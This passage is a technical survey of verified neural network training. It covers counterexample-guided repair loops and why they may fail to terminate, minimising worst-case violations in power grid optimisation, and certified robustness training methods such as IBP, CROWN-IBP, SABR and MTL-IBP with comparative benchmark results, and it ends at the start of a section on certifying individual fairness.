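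Recent work on control systems tries to get more information from each round. *Hyperlyve* (2026) describes training a Lyapunov function, whose steady decrease over time proves that a controlled system settles down. Its exact verifier returns counterexamples from across the input space, and a local search looks for worse violations near points where the decrease condition fails. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) looks for whole regions of likely violations. Finding them exactly is #P-hard, at least as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem, so the method uses a randomised approximation.

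### When the loop ends

Boetius and colleagues prove that the loop ends for a linear model with a linear requirement, provided the input region has finitely many corners and the solver always returns the worst counterexample. A linear function attains its worst value at a corner. If the solver returns the same corner twice, the retrained model already meets the requirement at its worst point, and therefore everywhere. The argument also covers a single ReLU or sigmoid unit on a box, because its output only rises or only falls as any one input increases. But a box with 784 inputs, one per pixel of an MNIST image, has $2^{784}$ corners, so the proof gives no useful limit on the running time.

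If the inputs are unbounded, the loop may never end. Suppose that

$$\max(0,\theta-x)+\max(0,-\theta)\ge1$$

must hold for every real number $x$, and that $J=\max(0,-\theta)$. Any $\theta\ge0$ has the lowest possible $J$, so training can start from $\theta=0$. If the solver returns $x=0$, retraining can move $\theta$ to 1. The solver can then return $x=1$, which moves $\theta$ to 2, and so on forever. The correct answer is $\theta=-1$, and every round moves further away from it.

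A verifier that returns an arbitrary counterexample can cause the same problem even on a bounded set. Suppose $\theta-x$ must be non-negative for $0\le x\le1$, and $J=|\theta|$. The worst counterexample is $x=1$, which gives the correct answer $\theta=1$ in one round. But a verifier could return 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on, always below 1/2. Retraining sets $\theta$ to each of these values in turn, so $\theta$ never passes 1/2.

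For ordinary networks on bounded input sets, Boetius and colleagues left open whether the loop always ends. A safety margin guarantees that it does under additional assumptions. Suppose every retraining step makes $s$ at least $\gamma>0$ at all old counterexamples, and $s$ never changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance between inputs. Then no new counterexample can lie within $\gamma/L$ of an old one, and a bounded set can hold only finitely many points that far apart. This is true no matter which counterexample the verifier returns. In the last example, a margin of 0.1 would force $\theta$ past 1 after at most about ten rounds. With many inputs, however, the limit is again far too large to be useful. If ten inputs range from 0 to 1 and $\gamma/L=0.01$, there is room for about $10^{20}$ counterexamples.

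Zavatteri and colleagues argue that their loop ends with high probability, but they leave a proof to future work. They reason that a finite number of examples is enough to learn the required function. However, such learning results only imply that errors will be rare on new examples from the same distribution, while the loop continues until there are no errors.

In practice, letting the verifier return any counterexample worked well. Boetius and colleagues repaired 34 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden units each. Within a limit of three hours per network, every repair succeeded when the verifier stopped at the first counterexample, but only 82.5% succeeded when it had to find the worst one. Using the worst counterexamples often reduced the number of rounds, but finding them took too long. The failures came from time limits or from retraining that could not remove all the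 counterexamples, and none looked like an endless loop.

Another of their tests shows that a loop can miss a solution that exists. For linear models that predict a record's position in a database, a solver can impose the requirement at every relevant corner at once. This finds suitable weights whenever they exist, apart from a small numerical margin. With a permitted error of 100 positions, 72% of the models could meet the requirement. An earlier version of Ouroboros, allowed only five rounds, succeeded for 30%, and another counterexample method, allowed only two, succeeded for 58%.

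### Minimising the worst violation in power grids

Grid operators repeatedly solve an optimisation problem called optimal power flow, which sets each generator's output to meet demand at the lowest cost within the grid's limits. A neural network can predict these settings 100 to 1,000 times faster, but its predictions may break the limits. Venzke and colleagues found that their trained networks' worst violations occurred at the edges of the range of demands used in training. They reduced the violations by training on a wider range than the networks would later face.

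Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2022), in *Minimizing Worst-Case Violations of Neural Networks*, put the worst violation directly into the training loss:

$$\Lambda_0L_0+\Lambda_{wc}L_{wc}$$

$L_0$ is the average prediction error, and $L_{wc}$ is the largest amount by which any generator setting can violate its limits when demand at each point of the grid varies between 60% and 100% of its nominal value. The factors $\Lambda_0$ and $\Lambda_{wc}$ set the balance between the two terms. After some ordinary training, each iteration solves a MILP to find the worst demand and the on-off state of every ReLU at that demand. With these states fixed, the problem becomes a linear program, and the software can differentiate its optimal value with respect to the weights. The worst-case term changes only the last layer's weights, because the worst violation was usually 8 to 10 times as sensitive to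 them as to the weights in other layers.

The networks had 45 hidden units. The table gives the worst violation in megawatts. Grid size is measured in buses, the connection points of the grid. The DC model is a linear approximation of the full AC equations.

| Grid | Ordinary training | Penalty at training examples | Solver in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC, 39 buses | 741 | 459 | 419 |
| DC, 57 buses | 1,708 | 1,230 | 361 |
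| DC, 118 buses | 2,374 | 2,334 | 1,801 |
| DC, 162 buses | 12,202 | 11,418 | 6,985 |
| AC, 39 buses | 42 | 42 | 0 |
| AC, 57 buses | 13 | 13 | 6 |
| AC, 118 buses | 8,679 | 9,069 | 4,659 |
| AC, 162 buses | 13,342 | 13,141 | 10,305 |

The solver reduced the worst violation in every case without raising the average test error. A penalty at the training examples was much less reliable, and on the AC grid with 118 buses it increased the worst violation. For the AC grid with 39 buses, the result is a proof that no generator setting breaks its limits for any demand in the range, but the proof does not cover power line limits. The proof for the AC grid with 162 buses has no practical value because the remaining violation is larger than the grid's maximum total demand of 7,239 megawatts. Training took one to two hours instead of three to five minutes.

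Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, replaced the exact solver during training with CROWN's upper bounds and ran a complete verifier only on the finished networks. This let them train networks with up to 750 hidden units for grids with up to 793 buses. The verifier can only check whether a violation stays below a given limit, so they narrowed down the limit by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. They treated a timeout as a failed check, so the final upper limit is still proven.

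Some of their networks predict the voltage at every bus, and all the other quantities are calculated from those voltages. The table shows these networks' results before and after adding the bounds to the loss. Generator violations are in per-unit values, which express power as a multiple of a reference value.

| Buses | Generator violation, proven limit | Generator violation, largest in 5,000 test cases | Line violation, proven limit | Training time (hours) |
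|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 68.89 → 0.73 | 0.10 → 0.30 | 10.96 → 0.00 | 1.39 → 1.55 |
| 118 | 70.98 → 2.32 | 1.21 → 1.48 | 8.25 → 0.61 | 1.33 → 1.51 |
| 300 | 171.85 → 17.20 | 3.80 → 3.70 | 5.28 → 0.71 | 5.94 → 7.95 |
| 793 | 3,820 → 4.66 | 0.75 → 0.76 | 38.33 → 2.12 | 19.88 → 28.32 |

The proven bounds on violations fell sharply, but the largest violations in the test cases barely changed or rose. For the 793-bus grid, the true worst generator violation was between 0.75 and 3,820 with ordinary training and is between 0.76 and 4.66 with the new training, so it may not have fallen. The verifier ran for at most 100 or 300 seconds per bound, and its bounds were very loose for the ordinary networks. The new training clearly improved how much the verifier can prove, including that no line on the 57-bus grid can exceed its limit. Training took at most 42% longer, a far smaller increase than with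 a MILP in every iteration.

### Signs of a failing loop

Recording the worst input in each round can show whether repairs are undoing one another. With the shared weight and a limit of 0.9, the worst input keeps switching between −1 and 1, and the worst output never falls below 1. A rising worst violation is another warning. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis also tested a faster method that starts from a trained network and penalises changes to the weights that matter most for its average accuracy. On the 162-bus grid, the worst violation fell by more than 25% in 25 iterations and then rose again. They suspect the penalty had begun to outweigh the worst-case term.

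Old counterexamples can also fail again after retraining. This is more likely when each update uses only the current worst input, but it can also happen with a stored collection if training does not fit every point. Ouroboros therefore tests the old counterexamples before it calls the verifier. It also rechecks requirements it proved in earlier rounds, because the weights have changed.

Solver time can jump unpredictably. Most of the robot networks needed less than two minutes of verification in total, but one with 100 hidden units needed 5,772 seconds, even though the same architecture took 38.5 seconds or less at other learning rates. Verification can also become easier. For the network that predicts the size of a query result, Wei and colleagues report that the first check was slow because the network was far from meeting the requirement, and the second check proved that the network met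 it.

If the error on ordinary data rises, counterexamples may have come to dominate the training set. For a second robot requirement, which compares mopping near people with mopping near animals, one run took 136 rounds and more than 14 hours. It added 118,480 examples to the original 8,840, and the test loss rose from 0.060 to 0.161. Aggregate measures can understate such damage. On the 793-bus grid, adding the bounds to the loss lowered the accuracy of total active power only from 99.2% to 98.7%, but the average accuracy at individual buses fell from 89.5% to 84.9%.

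### What the final proof covers

When the loop ends, the solver has proved that the network meets the requirement for every input in the stated set. The proof applies only to those exact weights, so the network needs a new check after further training or rounding. In the grid examples, the set contains every demand within the chosen range. Proofs for image classifiers usually cover much less. Boetius and colleagues repaired an MNIST network for groups of 25 training images, and each proof covers only those images and their allowed changes. Covering all 60,000 training images would take 60,000 proofs and still guarantee nothing about a new image.

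A given round may not reduce the worst violation, the loop may never end, and the network may lose accuracy on ordinary data. If time runs out, the upper bound from any completed solver call is still valid for the weights it checked, so it makes sense to save the weights with the lowest proven bound, which may not be the most recent. In the shared-weight example with the impossible limit of 0.9, this would save $w=2$, with a proven worst output of 1.0. No weight gives a lower worst output, but the loop does not prove this.

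## Training on provable upper bounds, and what it gains in certified robustness

A solver in the training loop would have to find the worst allowed version of every training image on each pass through the data. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 50,000 training images, and solving for each one takes far too long for networks that classify photographs well. Most certified image classifiers therefore train on an upper bound on the worst-case loss, which must be quick to compute and differentiable with respect to the weights.

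### Interval bounds and the certified loss

The interval limits in the earlier examples come from interval bound propagation (IBP). Suppose the inputs $h$ to a layer lie between $\underline h$ and $\overline h$, and write $c=(\overline h+\underline h)/2$ for the centre of this range and $r=(\overline h-\underline h)/2$ for its radius. The outputs $z=Wh+b$ of a linear layer then lie between

$$\underline z=Wc+b-|W|\,r\qquad\text{and}\qquad\overline z=Wc+b+|W|\,r,$$

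where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so its outputs lie between $\max(0,\underline z)$ and $\max(0,\overline z)$.

In the earlier two-unit network $f(x)=1-0.1h_1-0.1h_2$, with $3.5\le x_1\le4.5$ and $|x_2|\le0.05$, the input range has centre $(4,0)$ and radius $(0.5,\,0.05)$. The weights into each hidden unit have absolute values 1 and 6, so the unit's range has centre 4 and radius $0.5+6\times0.05=0.8$. Both units therefore lie between 3.2 and 4.8, so the output is at least $1-0.48-0.48=0.04$, the same lower limit as before.

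With several classes, the trainer needs a lower bound $\underline m_j$ on the margin between the correct class $y$ and each rival $j$. It helps to bound the difference between the two scores directly. If the scores are $3h$ and $2h$ and $h$ lies between 1 and 2, separate limits give a margin of at least $3-4=-1$, but the difference is simply $h$, which is at least 1. The certified loss puts these bounds into the cross-entropy:

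$$\mathcal L_{\text{ver}}(x,y)=\log\Bigl(1+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{-\underline m_j}\Bigr)$$

A smaller margin raises the cross-entropy, so $\mathcal L_{\text{ver}}$ is never below the worst-case loss. If $\mathcal L_{\text{ver}}$ is below $\log 2$ for an example, every $\underline m_j$ is positive, which certifies that example.

The limits widen quickly on the way through a network. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, found that most linear and convolutional layers multiply the radius by 10 to 100, and ReLUs only partly offset this. Early in training the bounds are so loose that training often diverges, according to Zhang and colleagues. Trainers therefore usually begin with an allowed change of zero and raise it gradually to the target radius $\epsilon$. Many also start from the ordinary loss and shift towards the certified one, using

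$$\kappa\,\ell\bigl(f_\theta(x),y\bigr)+(1-\kappa)\,\mathcal L_{\text{ver}}(x,y)$$

with $\kappa$ falling from 1 towards 0.

### How a loose bound costs accuracy

The two-peak function shows what such a bound does to the weights:

$$g(x)=\max(0,-x)+w\max(0,x-0.5),\qquad -1\le x\le1$$

The two units reach at most 1 and 0.5, so interval limits give an upper bound of $1+0.5w$ for $w\ge0$. The true maximum is only the larger of 1 and $0.5w$.

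| Weight $w$ | True worst output | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Lowering $w$ from 3 to 2 reduces both the true maximum and the bound. Below 2, the maximum stops falling because the left peak is higher and doesn't depend on $w$, but the bound keeps falling. Training on the bound alone therefore lowers $w$ to 0, where the right peak disappears. If the output must never exceed 1.2, every $w$ from 0 to 2.4 meets the requirement, but interval limits can prove this only up to $w=0.4$.

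The extra shrinking does damage if the data call for a right peak. Suppose the correct output at $x=1$ is 1, which requires $w=2$, and training minimises the squared error there plus the worst output. With the exact worst output, the best weight is $w=2$ and the error is zero. With the interval bound, the objective becomes

$$(0.5w-1)^2+1+0.5w,$$

which is lowest at $w=1$. The network then outputs 0.5 instead of 1 at $x=1$, and its true worst output is still 1. It has lost accuracy without becoming any safer.

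In a large network, the same pressure pushes the weights of every layer towards values for which interval limits are nearly exact. These are not usually the values that classify best, but they make the finished network easier to verify. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), a benchmark that retrains the main methods with common code, sampled altered MNIST digits and counted the unstable ReLUs, meaning those that switched on or off. For changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, networks trained with IBP had about a third as many unstable ReLUs as those trained with EDAC, a strong form of adversarial training (training on inputs found by attacks).

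### CROWN-IBP: a tighter bound at the output

CROWN-IBP, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses interval limits for the hidden layers and CROWN's linear bounds for the final margins. Computing CROWN bounds for every hidden layer as well would be much slower. The training loss is

$$\kappa\,\ell\bigl(f_\theta(x),y\bigr)+(1-\kappa)\,\mathcal L\bigl(-[(1-\beta)\,\underline m_{\text{IBP}}+\beta\,\underline m_{\text{CROWN-IBP}}],\,y\bigr),$$

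where $\mathcal L$ is the cross-entropy computed from the margins. Any weighted average of two valid lower bounds is itself a valid lower bound, so the second term without its factor is still a proven upper bound on the worst-case loss. During training $\beta$ falls from 1 to 0. The tighter bound thus helps at the start, when interval limits are loosest, and training ends with pure IBP.

For $g$ at $w=3$, CROWN's upper lines give the exact maximum of 1.5 and interval limits give 2.5, so $\beta=0.5$ gives a bound of 2.0. In the original experiments, CROWN-IBP raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 44.1% to 54.0% for changes of up to 2/255 (two brightness levels) per colour value. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3, certified accuracy rose from 91.5% to 93.0%.

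### SABR and MTL-IBP: adding attacks to the loss

SABR (Small Adversarial Bounding Regions), the method that Müller and colleagues proposed, applies interval limits to only a small part of the allowed set. It has three steps:

1. Run a PGD attack to find a harmful input $x_{\text{adv}}$.
2. Place a box of radius $\lambda\epsilon$ around it, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and move the box inwards if it sticks out of the allowed set. Call its centre $x_\lambda$.
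3. Compute the certified loss for this small box:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{SABR}}=\log\Bigl(1+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{-\underline m_j(x_\lambda,\,\lambda\epsilon)}\Bigr)$$

Here $\underline m_j(x_\lambda,\lambda\epsilon)$ bounds the margin only inside the small box. The method is ordinary IBP training when $\lambda=1$ and adversarial training when $\lambda=0$. Small boxes help more than proportionally because, as Müller and colleagues prove, halving the input radius more than halves the average radius after the ReLUs if a layer's units are more often off than on.

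For $g$ with $\lambda=0.1$, suppose the attack finds $x=1$. The small box runs from 0.8 to 1, where the first unit is off, so the bound is $0.5w$, which is exact at $w=3$. Once $w$ falls below 2, a successful attack returns $x=-1$ instead. The bound there is 1 for any $w$, so training no longer changes the right peak.

But if the attack starts at −0.1 and returns $x=-1$ while $w$ is still 3, the small box runs from −1 to −0.8 and gives a bound of 1, which is below the true worst output of 1.5. SABR's loss is therefore not a proven upper bound on the worst-case loss, even though the bound it uses is valid for the small box.

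MTL-IBP, from De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, averages the loss under attack and the certified loss for the whole set:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{MTL}}=(1-\alpha)\,\ell\bigl(f_\theta(x_{\text{adv}}),y\bigr)+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{ver}}(x,y),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1$$

In the earlier example, suppose this kind of average with $\alpha=0.1$ replaces the worst output. If the attack always finds the worst input, the best weight is $w=1.9$, compared with 1 for the pure interval bound, and the output at $x=1$ is 0.95 instead of 0.5. But if the attack returns $x=-1$ at $w=3$, the average is $0.9\times1+0.1\times2.5=1.15$, below the true worst output of 1.5, so MTL-IBP's loss is not an upper bound on the worst case either. A closely related method, CC-IBP, averages the margins before computing the cross-entropy, and its loss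 is never higher than MTL-IBP's for the same $\alpha$.

These networks need a strong verifier to prove their robustness after training. Kaulen and colleagues retrained a network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with SABR's published settings. CROWN alone certified 46.3% of the test images, whereas the original SABR network reached 62.8% with a complete verifier. For a network trained with IBP's published settings, CROWN certified 53.2%, close to the originally published 52.9%, so IBP, the older method, can look better than SABR when the verifier is weak.

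De Palma and colleagues call a loss expressive if a single parameter can move it continuously from the loss under attack to the certified loss. They consider this flexibility more important than the particular formula. They also found that the value that best approximates the true worst-case loss does not always produce the best network. The best value also depends on the verifier, because a weaker verifier requires more weight on the bound.

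In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) lowered the weight on the interval bound in a related loss from 0.05 to 0.0005, using TinyImageNet, which has photographs from 200 classes. Natural accuracy rose as the weight fell. Certified accuracy rose at first, because the network classified more images correctly, then dropped sharply because the verifier could no longer prove enough of them robust.

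### Why tighter bounds have trained worse networks

The triangle relaxation gives the exact maximum of $g$ for every $w\ge0$, so training on it would stop shrinking the right peak at $w=2$. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained the same MNIST network with several relaxations and found that tighter ones generally produced worse networks, contrary to what one would expect. They measured each relaxation's tightness by how much robustness it could certify on an ordinarily trained network.

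| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy at radius 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox (interval limits only for unstable ReLUs) | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP without the switch to IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ (two parallel lines around each unstable ReLU) | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

hBox provably certifies everything that IBP certifies on any given network, so with perfect optimisation, a network trained with hBox would score at least as well as one trained with IBP. Since hBox did worse, gradient training must have found worse weights with hBox than with IBP.

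Jovanović and colleagues attribute this mainly to two properties of the loss. With some relaxations, the loss jumps as the weights change, and with some it curves so sharply that the gradient poorly predicts the effect of a training step. The loss jumps with CROWN because CROWN bounds an unstable ReLU from below by either $h\ge0$ or $h\ge z$, and switches from the first to the second when the positive part of the input range becomes longer than the negative part.

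An example from Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, needs only one unit:

$$y=\max(0,x+w)+1,\qquad -1\le x\le1$$

For $w$ up to 1, the true minimum is 1, and interval bounds give exactly 1. CROWN's lower bound is 1 for $w\le0$ but equals $w$ for $w>0$, so it drops from 1 to almost 0 as $w$ passes zero. Suppose training starts at $w=0.1$ and follows the gradient to raise this bound. The gradient is 1, so $w$ increases, and the bound reaches 1 only at $w=1$. Decreasing $w$ to 0 would have restored the bound to 1 immediately, but the gradient at 0.1 does not reflect the jump at zero.

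Zhang and colleagues had conjectured another cause, that earlier linear relaxations restrict the network too much. When they trained a small MNIST network with one such relaxation, its weights did not grow and even shrank slightly at larger radii, while certified error rose. The weights kept growing under CROWN-IBP.

Balauca and colleagues respond by smoothing the loss. They replace it with its average over random changes to the weights:

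$$\mathcal L_\sigma(\theta)=\mathbb E_{\theta'\sim\mathcal N(\theta,\sigma^2I)}\bigl[\mathcal L(\theta')\bigr]$$

This average has no jumps. In the one-unit example with $\sigma=0.25$, the slope of the smoothed bound at $w=0.1$ is about −0.8 instead of 1, so a step that raises the bound now moves $w$ towards zero. Smoothing is sensitive to $\sigma$. On a small convolutional network, $\sigma=10^{-6}$ left a bad local minimum, $5\times10^{-5}$ removed it, and $5\times10^{-4}$ made the loss almost flat.

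In their comparison on one network, ordinary gradients gave a certified accuracy of 91.2% with IBP and 90.0% with DeepPoly, which is mathematically the same as CROWN. With smoothed gradients, IBP fell to 90.5% and DeepPoly rose to 91.9%. This supports the view that the difficulty lies in optimisation rather than tightness itself. But the best result was only 0.7 points above IBP with ordinary gradients, and in 2025 Mao and colleagues still described interval bounds as the most effective for training.

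Repairing the relaxations directly has proved difficult. Jovanović and colleagues tried various modifications, but improving one property often made another worse. SABR and MTL-IBP avoid the problem by keeping the well-behaved interval bounds and reducing their influence. Wider networks also improved certified accuracy in every setting tested in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023), although the gains diminished.

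### Natural and certified accuracy under equal conditions

Published comparisons often quote earlier results obtained with different verifiers, training schedules and amounts of tuning. Mao and colleagues instead trained all the methods on the same seven-layer convolutional network, corrected errors in how earlier code normalised batches of images, and tuned every method. The table gives natural accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent. For PGD training, the second number is accuracy under attack, because the verifier certified almost nothing.

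| Data and radius | Standard training, natural only | PGD training, natural / under attack | IBP | CROWN-IBP | SABR | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.5 | 99.5 / 99.0 | 98.9 / 98.3 | 98.9 / 98.2 | 99.1 / 98.4 | 99.2 / 98.4 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.5 | 99.4 / 93.8 | 98.5 / 93.8 | 98.5 / 93.9 | 98.7 / 93.7 | 98.7 / 93.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.3 | 88.7 / 72.4 | 67.5 / 56.0 | 67.6 / 57.1 | 77.9 / 63.6 | 78.8 / 64.4 |
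| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.3 | 78.7 / 35.9 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 48.3 / 32.6 | 52.7 / 35.3 | 54.3 / 35.4 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 48.0 | 46.8 / 33.2 | 26.8 / 19.8 | 28.4 / 22.1 | 30.6 / 21.0 | 36.0 / 27.7 |

Certified training lowers natural accuracy by at most about one point on MNIST, but by far more on photographs. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, PGD training loses 2.6 points compared with standard training, and MTL-IBP loses another 9.9. At 8/255, these losses are 12.6 and 24.4 points. Part of the total loss therefore comes from training for robustness, but most comes from making that robustness provable.

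In return, the network's true robustness is known much more precisely. At 2/255, IBP's network had an accuracy of 56.1% under attack, so the true share of images that stay correctly classified is between 56.0% and 56.1%. For MTL-IBP, it is between 64.4% and 67.7%. For the PGD-trained network, the attacks show only that it is at most 72.4%, and the proven lower limit is close to zero, although the network may well be more robust than MTL-IBP's.

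The certified accuracy of "about zero" for PGD training comes from ten test images per setting, and the verifier ran out of time on all of them. De Palma later checked 500 images per data set on his own PGD-trained networks. The verifier certified 1.2% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and none at 8/255, but 17.4% on TinyImageNet. So adversarial training can produce some provable robustness when the allowed changes are very small.

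Equal tuning also shrank the apparent progress since IBP. On MNIST at 0.3, the best recent method, TAPS, had a published lead over IBP of 0.52 points in certified accuracy, but under equal conditions the lead was 0.15 points. TAPS uses interval bounds for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest. The gains at small radii on photographs held up much better. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, MTL-IBP beat IBP by more than 8 points in certified accuracy and 11 in natural accuracy.

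The reason may be that training can constrain the weights less at small radii. Mao and colleagues compared the width of each network's interval bounds with the width of the best possible bounds for a locally linear version of that network. At small radii, the networks with the loosest interval bounds had the highest certified accuracy, because a complete verifier could make up for the looseness. There was no such clear pattern at large radii, where constraining the weights too little can reduce certified accuracy.

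Certified networks also tend to fail on the same images. In the benchmark, 452 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits could not be certified at radius 0.3 with any of the six certified training methods. If the failures were independent, the expected number would be about zero. Some images are apparently hard for all six methods, so combining the methods would certify fewer additional images than their individual failure rates suggest.

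### Comparing whole trade-offs

A single pair of accuracies can still mislead, because every method has settings that exchange natural accuracy for certified accuracy, and one method may look better only because its developers preferred a different balance. Kaulen and colleagues instead compared each method's Pareto front, the settings for which no other setting tried was better on one accuracy without being worse on the other. They tried 300 settings for each method, data set and radius, then ran a complete verifier on the most promising networks.

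No method was best in every setting. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and on TinyImageNet, SABR was generally best for high natural accuracy and MTL-IBP for high certified accuracy. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, all four methods in the main comparison contributed points to the combined front. IBP and CROWN-IBP did best where natural accuracy was higher, and SABR and MTL-IBP did best where certified accuracy was higher, but the differences were modest.

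Much of the progress reported for new methods reflected poor tuning of old ones. At a perturbation radius of 8/255, better settings raised IBP's natural accuracy from a published 48.9% to 52.6%, while its certified accuracy stayed at about 35%. At 2/255, they raised CROWN-IBP's natural accuracy from the 67.6% reported in the 2025 benchmark to 76.3%, and its certified accuracy from 57.1% to 60.9%. It was important for these older methods to train longer on the ordinary loss and to shift gradually from the ordinary to the certified loss, a practice later work had abandoned.

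Recent methods had also been undertuned. On TinyImageNet, the original SABR paper reported 28.9% natural and 20.5% certified accuracy. Better settings raised these to 40.6% and 28.9%, a larger improvement than most new methods have claimed.

These figures are somewhat too high as estimates for new images, because Kaulen and colleagues followed the field's habit of choosing settings on the test set. When they chose settings on separate images, the fronts for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 were worse for every method. They also found that changing only the random seed could shift results by up to about half a point, so smaller differences are not a good reason to prefer one method over another.

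### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

PGD-trained networks classify more accurately than certified ones but are hard to verify. Two methods from 2026 try to combine accuracy with verifiability through distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. In both methods, the teacher is a PGD-trained network with the same architecture as the student.

De Palma's method, CC-Dist, makes the student imitate the teacher's features, which are the values that enter the last layer. Let $t_i$ be the teacher's features for the unaltered image. For the student, CC-Dist averages the features under attack with their interval limits, just as CC-IBP does with margins, to obtain a range from $\underline h_i$ to $\overline h_i$. It then adds a penalty to the CC-IBP loss:

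$$\mathcal L_{\text{CC-Dist}}=\mathcal L_{\text{CC-IBP}}+\beta\sum_i\max\bigl\{(\underline h_i-t_i)^2,\;(\overline h_i-t_i)^2\bigr\}$$

Here $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CC-Dist raised natural accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%, averaged over six repetitions. At 8/255, natural accuracy rose by about one point, but the change in certified accuracy was within experimental noise.

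AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, uses the teacher's class probabilities $P_t$ instead of its features:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{AD-CERT}}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(P_t(x)\,\|\,P_s(x_{\text{adv}})\bigr)+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{ver}}(x,y)$$

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the student's probabilities $P_s$ for the attacked image match the teacher's for the original. With an ordinary label, the loss would keep falling as the margin grew. Training the student on attacked images is essential. In a test without the certified loss, a student that imitated its teacher only on unaltered CIFAR-10 images had 30.7% accuracy under attack at 2/255, compared with the teacher's 72.4%.

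The next table compares both methods with the tuned methods of Kaulen and colleagues, again with natural accuracy first. Where they list two settings for a method, the table uses the one with the higher certified accuracy.

| Data and radius | IBP, tuned | SABR, tuned | MTL-IBP, tuned | CC-Dist | AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 69.2 / 56.0 | 80.2 / 64.4 | 79.9 / 64.5 | 81.6 / 64.4 | 79.2 / 65.1 |
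| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 51.0 / 35.4 | 54.9 / 35.0 | 54.2 / 35.3 | 55.2 / 35.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 32.1 / 21.6 | 40.6 / 28.9 | 39.8 / 30.7 | 43.9 / 27.6 | 40.1 / 28.2 |

Distillation gives CC-Dist the highest natural accuracy in each row. AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, but only by about half a point. On TinyImageNet, tuned MTL-IBP has a certified accuracy 2.5 points higher than AD-CERT's, with nearly the same natural accuracy and no teacher. Careful tuning can evidently matter as much as a new loss, though small differences mean little because the studies used different code and verification settings.

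A direct comparison between the two distillation methods leads to the same conclusion. Melis and colleagues trained both with the same teacher, code and verifier. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, AD-CERT certified 65.2% of images and CC-Dist 59.8%. But Melis and colleagues ran both with settings they had chosen for AD-CERT, and CC-Dist's published result is 64.4%. They acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap.

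Students are still considerably less accurate than their teachers. On CIFAR-10, the natural accuracy of AD-CERT's student was 9.5 points below its teacher's at 2/255 and 19.9 points below at 8/255. The problem is worse on larger image datasets. On ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with changes of up to 1/255, CC-Dist reached 28.6% natural and 14.1% certified accuracy, while its teacher reached 40.3% natural accuracy.

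At radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10, all five methods in the table certify 35% to 36% of the test images. SortNet, an architecture whose outputs cannot change by more than the largest change to a pixel, certified 40.4% with a natural accuracy of 54.8%. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limits at this radius. If so, further changes to the training loss would not close the gap.

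## Training for certified individual fairness

A robustness certificate covers changes to a known input, such as a photograph in the test set, whereas a fairness certificate may have to cover people who are not in any data set. This is because a new loan applicant, for example, is unlikely to match anyone in the lender's records.

### One applicant or every applicant

Write a person as $(x,a)$, where $a$ holds the protected attributes and $x$ holds everything else. The network answers "yes" if its score $f_\theta(x,a)$ is zero or more, and $D_\theta(x,a)$ stands for this decision. Someone also has to decide which people count as similar. A common rule gives each unprotected feature a tolerance $\delta_i$ and lets the protected attributes take any value:

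$$S(x,a)=\{(x',a'):\;|x'_i-x_i|\le\delta_i\text{ for every }i\}$$

With all tolerances at zero, similar people differ only in protected attributes. The network is locally fair at one person $(x,a)$ if

$$D_\theta(x',a')=D_\theta(x,a)\quad\text{for all }(x',a')\in S(x,a),$$

and globally fair if this holds for every possible person $(x,a)$.

Suppose a lender's network computes the score $f(x,a)=x-5+a$, where $x$ is annual income in units of \$10,000, from 0 to 10, and $a$ is 0 or 1 depending on the applicant's group. Applicants in group 0 need an income of \$50,000 to get the loan, while those in group 1 need only \$40,000. If the four applicants on file earn \$20,000, \$30,000, \$70,000 and \$90,000, changing any applicant's group would not change the decision. The network is locally fair at all four, but an applicant earning \$45,000 would get the loan in group 1 and not in group 0.

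In *CertiFair*, Khedr and Shoukry (2023) trained networks on the Adult income data with a penalty for unfairness around the training examples. For a tolerance of 0.03 on features scaled from 0 to 1, a verifier found no violation near any of the data, but it could certify only 66% of the whole input space.

### Two linked copies of the network

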